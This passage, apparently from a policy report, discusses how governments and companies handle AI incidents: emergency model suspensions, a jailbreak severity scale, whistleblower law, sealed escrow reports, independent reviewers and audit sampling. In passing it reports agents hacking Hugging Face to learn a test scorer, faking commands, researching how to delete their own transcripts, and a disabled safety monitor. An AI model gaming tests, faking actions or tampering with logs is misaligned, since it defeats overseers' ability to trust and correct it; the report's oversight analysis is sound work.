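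Finally, somebody outside the department should review the decision quickly. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended. For AI cases, a court would be safer than a board, because the president can now dismiss the members of most such boards.

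### Emergencies that cannot wait

One objection is that some dangers leave no time to consult the developer. If thousands of people were using a model to attack hospitals, giving the developer a day to comment would be unreasonable, and even a quiet consultation could tip off the attackers.

Officials should be able to suspend a model at once on a signed statement that it poses an imminent danger, but the suspension should end after, say, three days unless they have given reasons, considered the company's reply and persuaded a judge to extend it. A mistaken three-day shutdown would cost the company about a sixth as much as one lasting 18 days, so the limit would make it easier to justify acting quickly on incomplete evidence. Officials should need new evidence to suspend the same model again. Otherwise, they could repeat the suspension every three days.

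Officials also often have more time than they claim. Amazon shared its report with the administration on Thursday night, and Anthropic says the first demand came at 1 p.m. on Friday. If that is right, the government could have sent the company its concerns overnight without delaying anything. In February, Hegseth described Anthropic as a security risk but gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using its products, which left time to wait for the company's reply.

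### Agreeing in advance on what counts as severe

A hearing would settle little if nobody had decided beforehand how serious a weakness had to be to justify withdrawing a model. When Anthropic announced that the controls were over, it proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how much further does it take an attacker than other available tools, including weaker models?
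- **Breadth:** for how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can someone get hold of the technique?

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using against power grids, Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

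The scale would have narrowed the argument over Fable. Anthropic would have scored the capability gain as very low because other models could do the same work. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked Mythos's full abilities would have scored it as very high. Both sides could then have tested how much capability the bypass added instead of arguing about recklessness and wellness retreats.

The June proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores, and this could decide the outcome. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. A well-known, easy trick that gives attackers no new abilities would score 0, 0, 3 and 3. A method that gave attackers a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that only a few experts could find or use, would score 3, 3, 0 and 0. If officials add the scores, both get 6 out of 12, although the first is harmless and the second could be disastrous in the hands of a foreign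 intelligence service. A better rule would restrict a model only if the capability gain reached a set minimum, and would use the other scores to decide how quickly to act.

Developers also benefit from a lenient severity scale, and officials may want a vague one that leaves them free to act. Software security partly solves this problem with a common scale, maintained by an independent association of security teams, which companies and governments use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Analysts still often give the same flaw different scores, so a shared scale does not remove judgement. For AI, a team chosen by the developer and another chosen by the government could score each jailbreak separately and publish any large difference with their reasons. Officials could still restrict a model that both teams had rated as low risk, but they would have to explain why.

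## Reports from employees

Officials can score a jailbreak or hear a company's reply only after somebody tells them about the problem. If the managers in the October example don't report the disabled monitor, officials will most likely hear about it from the engineer who found it. Protecting employees who report incidents raises p, the chance that a hidden incident comes out, which also makes managers more willing to report incidents themselves.

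Political distrust weakens this channel too, because engineers have to choose which official to tell. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general or to "a federal authority". In December 2026, an OpenAI engineer who goes to the attorney general, Rob Bonta, is helping the other side in a lawsuit against their employer. An Anthropic engineer who goes to a federal agency is informing an administration whose president has called the company "radical left". Either engineer may want a fault fixed without helping the company's opponents. If the official is an ally of the company, the engineer may fear that the report will be ignored or that managers will learn who sent it.

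A report that an employee makes to one official may reach others. Under the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, California's attorney general may forward employees' reports as widely as companies' own, including to federal officials. An Anthropic engineer who reported to the state to avoid the federal government could still have the report sent to federal officials.

### What SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 also protects reports of a danger that breaks no law, but only from "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must be specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the definition of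 covered employees could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that courts may have to decide.

The October engineer would have trouble reporting the disabled monitor as a danger, since one missing log on a coding job hardly threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The engineer could instead report that the company broke the law by not disclosing a critical safety incident, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the vague deception category applied. The strongest basis for a report is probably the company's own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. If the framework promises continuous monitoring and managers let models run without it, any employee can report the violation, though a company can avoid this by promising less in its framework.

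Besides the attorney general and federal authorities, covered employees can report to a manager or to a covered colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 does not expressly protect telling a journalist or the public, even when the danger is imminent, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. LawAI also criticises the outside channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a rule that requires officials to keep the identity of callers to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline confidential, but only during their initial review.

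Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter it must show the disclosures and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. But nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to identify who made a report, and it could soon do so if only six people knew about the disabled monitor. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so a sincere employee with weak grounds could be identified, fired and left without a claim under SB 53.

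An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Courts can block retaliation while a case continues, but they must consider the effect on other employees when making that decision. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Luskin (2025) writes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law does not specify back pay or damages and lets companies require private arbitration.

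### What the late amendments removed

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted the new protections to employees in safety roles, according to an investigation by San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and some of them do red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The new protections therefore do not cover a contractor who learns that a developer has ignored a dangerous test result.

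Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the change. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies worried about their trade secrets and about insiders using the protections unfairly. Business groups quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) argued that existing law was sufficient and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for a field in which researchers disagree about risk. The second objection has some merit, since employees also benefit from a clear standard. But the final law kept the phrase without clarifying it and reduced the number of people who could rely on it.

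A covered employee who warns of a catastrophe before it happens is protected if they have reasonable cause, even without proof, so San Francisco Public Press is wrong to describe warnings before harm occurs as unprotected. The gap is in warnings about smaller dangers, such as a model that might kill ten people, which are protected only if the company has also broken a law. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, by contrast, protect workers and contractors who report any safety hazard.

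### Dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. Kim says that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to company leaders, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SB 53 was not yet in force then, and California's older law protects only reports of illegality. This may explain why Kim claims in the suit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

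A senior safety executive at OpenAI lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, and that remaining staff will notice.

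OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute that became public in early October. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo (2026), *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*) and called their conduct a "breach of trust" (AP (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates the labs' control, because Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did.

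Both accounts of the October firings could be partly true. An employee who wants to be believed needs evidence, and copying or sharing internal documents may break a legitimate confidentiality rule. SB 53 protects employees who give information to the listed recipients, but it doesn't say how they may collect it. A company can therefore punish an employee for how they handled documents and deny that it is punishing the warning. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting employees tell an official which logs to ask for and requiring the official to order the company to preserve them.

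### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers contractors and protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths.

The EU's AI Act relies on the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online channel where people can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. The directive's protection against retaliation extends to reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when officials have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment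 rights against an employer in California.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The standalone bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The table compares it with the Californian and European rules.

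| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| What people may report | Legal violations; for safety staff, also catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat its purpose | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Reports to legislators | Unclear | Not a standard channel | Yes |
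| Going public | Not expressly protected | Protected in some cases | Not expressly protected |
| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Employers cannot waive the directive's rights by contract | Banned |

Two narrower bills were also before the House in late 2026. One, from two Democrats and a Republican, would protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)). According to Newsroom America, the other would expand protection for people who work for contractors, and House leaders scheduled it for the floor on 30 November.

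### The offices behind the promises

Whistleblower rights depend on the offices that enforce them, and President Trump has replaced the heads of several since 2025. In January 2025 he fired about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including those at the Defense and Labor departments. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful because he had not given Congress the required notice and reasons. She did not reinstate the inspectors general because he could have given notice and fired them again. Employees of AI companies that sell to the government take complaints of retaliation to the inspector general of the agency involved.

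In February 2025 Trump also fired Hampton Dellinger, who led the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Dellinger sued but dropped the case in March after an appeals court let the removal take effect. The board that hears federal employees' appeals then had too few members to decide cases for about six months. The Supreme Court's later ruling in *Slaughter* makes such removals harder to challenge. These offices don't protect engineers at private companies, but they would matter to the government evaluators the SAFE AI Act proposes placing inside AI companies, who might see their own agency suppress a finding.

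Grassley's bill would send complaints to the labour secretary, whom the president can also dismiss. But if the secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and a jury. A secretary who favoured the company could therefore delay a case by only about six months. A quick final decision against the employee would leave only an appeal, so the bill would protect employees better if they could take their case to a jury even after a final decision.

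### How often employees go outside, and what it costs them

Most employees who report misconduct tell their employer first. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), based on a national survey of American workers, found that 18% of those who reported misconduct had ever reported it outside the company, and only 2% had reported it solely to outsiders. Managers therefore often know whom to suspect when a regulator contacts them.

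*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. These cases show that being right offers employees little protection, but the sample leaves out those whose warnings never became public, so it can't show how often whistleblowers in general face retaliation.

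Retaliation cases are also hard to win. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the Labor Department's initial stage and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly found that officials also read the law's coverage narrowly. Grassley's bill uses the same department and much the same procedure, which is a good reason to define the bill's coverage precisely.

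### Sealed accounts that open together

Many people would speak up if a colleague did too, but don't want to be first. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed letting people deposit an allegation with a third party, who would keep it sealed until a preset condition was met, such as a second allegation against the same person. The nonprofit Callisto has used this idea for reports of sexual assault on American campuses since 2015. A student can save a dated account and ask Callisto to act on it only if somebody else names the same attacker.

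Suppose three engineers know about the disabled monitor. Each values having the incident exposed at 40 and expects to lose 20 by speaking up if at least one colleague backs them up. An engineer who speaks alone would lose 100 and achieve nothing, because managers would deny the story. Each engineer thinks each colleague has a 50% chance of joining in, so the chance that at least one would is 75%. These numbers are hypothetical.

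| Choice | If a colleague joins (75%) | If nobody joins (25%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report openly | +20 | −100 | −10 |
| Deposit a sealed account | +20 | 0 | +15 |

Without escrow, each engineer stays silent, and the others, who can predict this, expect even less support. Escrow gives each engineer a reason to deposit an account, and knowing this makes the others more confident of support. The accounts are opened once two have been deposited.

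Accounts can be matched only if they share an identifier. Callisto uses the attacker's identity, and engineers could use the job number in the company's records. A broad identifier, such as the name of the model, would match accounts of unrelated events.

Encryption can keep the holder from reading an account until a second, matching one arrives. *Callisto: A Cryptographic Approach to Detecting Serial Perpetrators of Sexual Misconduct* (Rajan et al., 2018) describes a method that works because two points determine a line. Suppose the job number produces the secret line y = 3x + 7, and the key that opens the accounts is 7, the value of y where x is 0. The first engineer's deposit contains the point (1, 10), which lies on countless lines and so can't be used alone to find the key. The second contains (2, 13). Together the points give a slope of 3 and a key of 7. The real system uses far larger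 numbers and extra safeguards.

Escrow fails when there is only one witness, because the witness's report is never released. The witness may also feel they have done their duty and not warn anyone else. A second condition for release would help, such as a victim reporting the same event. Engineers who see an immediate danger should not use escrow.

Dishonest people could also abuse a system that keeps accounts sealed until two match. Two engineers could agree on a false story, so a match doesn't prove that a claim is true. A manager who suspected a leak could deposit a fake account with the same job number as a real one, causing the real one to be opened. Matched accounts should therefore go to an independent lawyer, who checks both before anyone else learns the names.

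A court could order the holder to hand over what it has. Encryption limits the damage, but records of who made a deposit might remain. In the example, an engineer whose name leaks suffers the full loss of 100 if nobody else joins. Depositing is still worthwhile unless the chance of such a leak exceeds 60%. That limit drops to about 5% if the engineer thinks each colleague has only a 10% chance of joining, so the holder needs stronger security where employees have little trust in one another.

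Escrow could reduce the number of incidents that come out. In the earlier example, 18 people each had a 2% chance of revealing an incident, so it had about a 30% chance of coming out. If they used escrow instead and were no more willing to speak, there would be only a 5% chance that at least two of them would deposit reports. Each person's willingness would have to triple, to about 6%, to restore the 30% chance. Escrow should therefore supplement direct reporting, not replace it.

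SB 53 would not clearly protect someone who deposited a report with a private escrow service, because the service is not among the recipients the law lists. A law could fix this by naming the service as a recipient.

### Partisan employees who are right

Some employees who report incidents will have political motives. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, and filed his suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut. Neither fact is relevant to whether xAI neglected safety testing. Mark Felt, the FBI official who secretly helped reporters investigate Watergate, resented being passed over to lead the bureau, but much of what he told them was true.

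Britain no longer makes whistleblower protection depend on motive. Its 1998 law originally protected most disclosures only if the worker made them in good faith. In 2004 the Court of Appeal ruled against a worker who had believed her allegations but had made them mainly out of personal antagonism towards her manager. In 2013 Parliament replaced the good-faith condition with a requirement that workers reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest, though tribunals can still cut compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. The EU directive's preamble states that motives are irrelevant to protection. Under both SB 53's ban on retaliation and Grassley's bill, protection depends on the employee's belief.

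A test of motive would work especially badly in AI companies. An employer's lawyers could search an engineer's donations and old posts for evidence of partisanship, and anyone who had donated to either AI super PAC network would hesitate to report a real failure. A test of reasonable belief focuses on the logs instead. It still excludes people who invent incidents and can exclude those who ignore obvious evidence against their claim.

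An employee's motive is still useful to investigators, because a partisan may leave out facts that favour the company. Investigators should ask the company for the missing context before drawing conclusions. Requiring reasonable belief also doesn't stop an employee from timing a true report to influence an election. Legislators can limit that risk by protecting confidential reports to a custodian at any time, but protecting publication only when officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

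## Checking whether reports are complete and true

Officials usually suspect that a company reports what flatters it and hides the rest, although a partisan employee may do the opposite and leave out facts that favour the company. To test the officials' suspicion, someone has to check whether the reported event happened as described, whether the company left out other events, and whether its interpretation is fair.

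A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how Chinese hackers had obtained a key to its customers' email. It later realised that it lacked evidence for this explanation, but left it uncorrected for months. OpenAI's public log seems to have described incidents accurately, but it left out most of those that California says the company admitted to.

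Unfair interpretation is harder to catch. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the document was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public wording was consistent with the estimate but sounded more certain and more reassuring.

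### Public investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but can't fine anyone or write safety rules. Under its regulations, investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and others decide blame and liability. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

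The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates because manufacturers know their aircraft best. Engineers from manufacturers, airlines and unions help gather the facts, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board can restrict a company that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had given reporters unpublished details about a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines jet. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually cut off an outside reviewer's access.

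Congress also barred litigants from using the board's final report, which states the probable cause, in lawsuits for damages, though they can use the investigators' factual reports. An AI version of this rule would need broader wording to make much difference to a case like California's against OpenAI, which seeks penalties and a court order.

Even investigators with subpoena power can't obtain a record that nobody made. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the Alaska jet's panel and put it back without the bolts that secured it, and Boeing could find no record of the removal. Investigators would face the same problem with a developer that doesn't log its agents' actions.

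The Cyber Safety Review Board had weaker powers than the NTSB. Its 15 founding members were federal officials and private security experts, with a Homeland Security official as chair and a Google executive as deputy. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Even so, it concluded in its 2024 report that the Microsoft break-in was preventable and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft corrected its explanation of the stolen key only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

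That is good evidence that a board can be tough on a powerful company without being able to compel it. But the board's private-sector members often worked for competitors of the companies under review, and had to step aside when their employers had a stake. The board also had some choice of subject. Its founding order told it to start with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation that reached several federal agencies, but it started with the Log4Shell flaw.

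The Homeland Security Department dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon stopped because it had no investigators of its own to continue the work. The NTSB's permanent staff, by contrast, kept investigating accidents after President Trump fired the agency's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in May 2025. A body that investigates AI incidents would therefore benefit from having a professional staff and being established by statute, even if the president can replace its leaders.

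### Reviewers chosen by the company

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike on the technical investigation, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the two research groups published a separate 91-page report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). Outsiders have a harder time judging CrowdStrike's contribution, because OpenAI published the internal investigation's findings under its own name.

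For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its staff. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also found faked commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

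OpenAI set the limits of the review. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded its investigation process and planned fixes. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the researchers' private report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases METR flagged.

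The researchers also had so much data that they had to let GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, do much of the reading. They noticed no lies, but admitted that they might have missed some.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its bigger conflict of interest is that it needs companies to invite it back. The researchers acknowledged that worries about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

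Critics think this makes such reviewers useless as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for METR, requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company, which is a fairly weak requirement by accountants' standards.

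But METR does contradict companies that give it access. In May 2026, it found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Gyges is therefore more convincing about METR's lack of authority than in doubting its independent judgment. A reviewer that depends on a company's invitation can examine the incidents the company chooses to show, but would struggle to find any it has hidden.

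### The cost of redaction

In its closest look at a company, METR saw a great deal but could publish little of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

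Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic explains that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing a faster way to build models could increase the danger that the assessment was about, but the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic also had a business reason to withhold it. Outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction, or whether the hidden evidence supports the low or high end of METR's range.

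METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. This stopped Anthropic from passing off a heavily edited assessment as complete, and let METR publish an unwelcome judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who accuses Anthropic of exaggerating danger would have trouble explaining why the company had played down that possibility.

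Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face review, also points out that companies' safety claims are often too vague for anyone to verify. A reviewer can verify an incident report, such as one that a model entered another company's system on a given day, much more easily than a claim that "risk is low".

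Where the evidence has to stay secret, a second reviewer whom the company did not choose could read it in full and say publicly whether it supports the first reviewer's conclusions. The company could also be required to give a reason for each redaction. Many technical secrets in AI lose their value quickly, so the company could have to publish each redacted passage after, say, a year unless the reason still applied.

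### Auditors at the government's request

Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire external auditors, but the auditors have no fixed deadline, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor who reported to such a committee would be somewhat better protected from pressure by managers than one who reported to managers.

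The table compares the auditors with the other checkers.

| Checker | Who pays | Who selects | Who can dismiss | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Congress | President, with Senate consent | President | The board, which must protect trade secrets |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security Department | Homeland Security Department | Homeland Security Department | Homeland Security Department |
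| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending access | OpenAI |
| Accord auditors | The company | The company | The company, unless the contract says otherwise | Depends on the contract |

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator changed this system for a random group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants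 then polluted less.

Governments could copy this for AI by having developers pay into a common fund and choosing each auditor at random from a qualified list. Random selection would also stop officials from sending a friendly auditor to an ally and a hostile one to a critic. The scheme would work less well than in Gujarat, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and nobody can check a judgement about risk by repeating a measurement, as an engineer can with smoke.

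### Finding what a company left out

An auditor who checks only the incidents a company has reported cannot find the ones it left out. The auditor needs a second list to compare them with, such as the alerts from the company's monitoring system.

Suppose those alerts show 100 incidents last year, and the company left 10 of them out of its incident register. The auditor picks 20 of the 100 at random and looks for each in the register. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten missing incidents is

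80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095.

The auditor would therefore miss all ten about 10% of the time. Checking 40 incidents would reduce this to less than 0.5%.

The auditor's chance of finding a missing incident depends mostly on the share of the list checked. If the ten missing incidents were scattered among 10,000 alerts, most of them false alarms, the auditor would have to check about 2,000 for the same chance. If the company had hidden only one incident, checking one-fifth of the list would miss it 80% of the time. Auditors should therefore check all of the most serious alerts and sample the rest.

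Even an audit with a 20% chance of detecting a hidden incident can change a company's decision. In the earlier cost comparison, a hidden incident had a 30% chance of becoming known without an audit. The audit raises this to 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). Concealing the incident then costs the company about 35 on average, while reporting it costs 30, so the company reports it. But auditors who sample alerts can't find an incident that no monitor flagged, so they should also examine some raw logs.

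METR ran a similar test at OpenAI. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR objected that they were incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader set. The researchers then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the broader set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not reveal an event missing from both.

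#### Registers that show tampering

A company could also delete an incident from its register before an audit. Software can make this detectable by giving each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes or removes entry 40, the fingerprints from that entry on no longer match. The company would send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day, so it could not secretly recalculate the fingerprints to hide the change. It could still correct mistakes by adding a dated entry.

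Public registers of this kind have already exposed incomplete reporting in web security. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2015 Google used such a register to discover that Symantec, a certificate issuer, had created certificates for Google's sites without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the register within minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses nobody had registered.

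A register like this proves that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the company entered every incident. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical tools for overseeing AI models in use and found that most rely on existing technology, but are dependable only if the company running the model cooperates. Models may also tamper with their logs, since OpenAI's agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. Logs should therefore go straight to a system that the models can't reach.

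#### Comparing reports with those of victims

People outside the company sometimes have the best evidence. The State Department, one of the victims, discovered the Microsoft email break-in before Microsoft did. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI did, as Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien recount in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. If victims and cloud providers reported to the same office as developers, its staff could compare the reports and ask about any incident that only one side had reported.

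They could also estimate how many incidents neither side reported, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer reports 60 break-ins by its models, victims report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer reported 12 of the victims' 20, or 60%. If it reports 60% of all break-ins, there were about 100, and about 40 are missing from its list. Victims reported 8 of those, so neither side reported about 32.

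The estimate assumes that developers are no more likely to report a break-in when the victim has noticed it. They probably are more likely to, because they have little reason to hide what the victim already knows. The true number would then be higher than 100. The method also doesn't work for incidents that have no outside victim, such as the October example.

### When the inspectors are partisan

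Companies can reasonably object that an inspector's random access to their logs could do them serious harm if misused. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A company that had criticised the president would have reason to worry about who saw its results, although the request is not evidence that anyone distorted a test.

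Private inspectors can also become partisan symbols. In 2016 the Democratic National Committee hired CrowdStrike to investigate a hack, and the firm blamed Russian intelligence. The FBI relied on CrowdStrike's copies of the data and did not examine the servers itself. American intelligence agencies also blamed Russia, but Trump continued to cast doubt on CrowdStrike, and in 2019 he raised the subject with Ukraine's president. Investigators can reduce such doubts by letting a second team examine the original evidence.

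One remedy is for the company and the government to choose a panel together. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one member and the two appointees pick a third. But in an experiment by Puig and Strezhnev (2017, *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*), arbitration professionals who knew which side had appointed them tended to favour it. It would be better to give both sides a list of, say, nine qualified inspectors, let each strike out three, and draw the panel from the remaining names without telling the inspectors who had objected to whom.

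Another remedy is to include members of both parties among the inspectors. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Cross and Tiller (1998) studied three-judge panels of the federal appeals court in Washington, in cases where established doctrine went against the politics of the panel's majority. Panels with one judge from the other party followed the doctrine 62% of the time, and single-party panels 33%. Even an outvoted member can apparently restrain the others, perhaps by threatening to expose them in a dissent. However, these judges have jobs for life, and inspectors without that security might be less willing to dissent.

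Bipartisan commissions have a mixed record. The commission on the September 11 attacks had five members from each party and published a unanimous report less than four months before the 2004 presidential election. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis had six members chosen by Democrats and four chosen by Republicans, and the majority published its conclusions over the objections of all four Republican appointees. The Federal Election Commission is evenly divided by law and often deadlocks over whether to act against a campaign.

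A panel split evenly between the parties seems to work better for establishing what happened than for deciding whom to punish. It is also safer to let the staff publish agreed facts without waiting for the members to agree on what those facts mean. A bipartisan AI panel could then release a timeline from the logs within weeks, and its members could publish separate opinions on whether the developer had been careless.

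## Publishing incident information to a divided public

Even when a bipartisan panel agrees on what happened, two campaigns can quote its account for opposite purposes. Whoever publishes incident information has to decide what to release, when and under whose name, knowing that many readers have already taken sides.

### What Democrats and Republicans agree on

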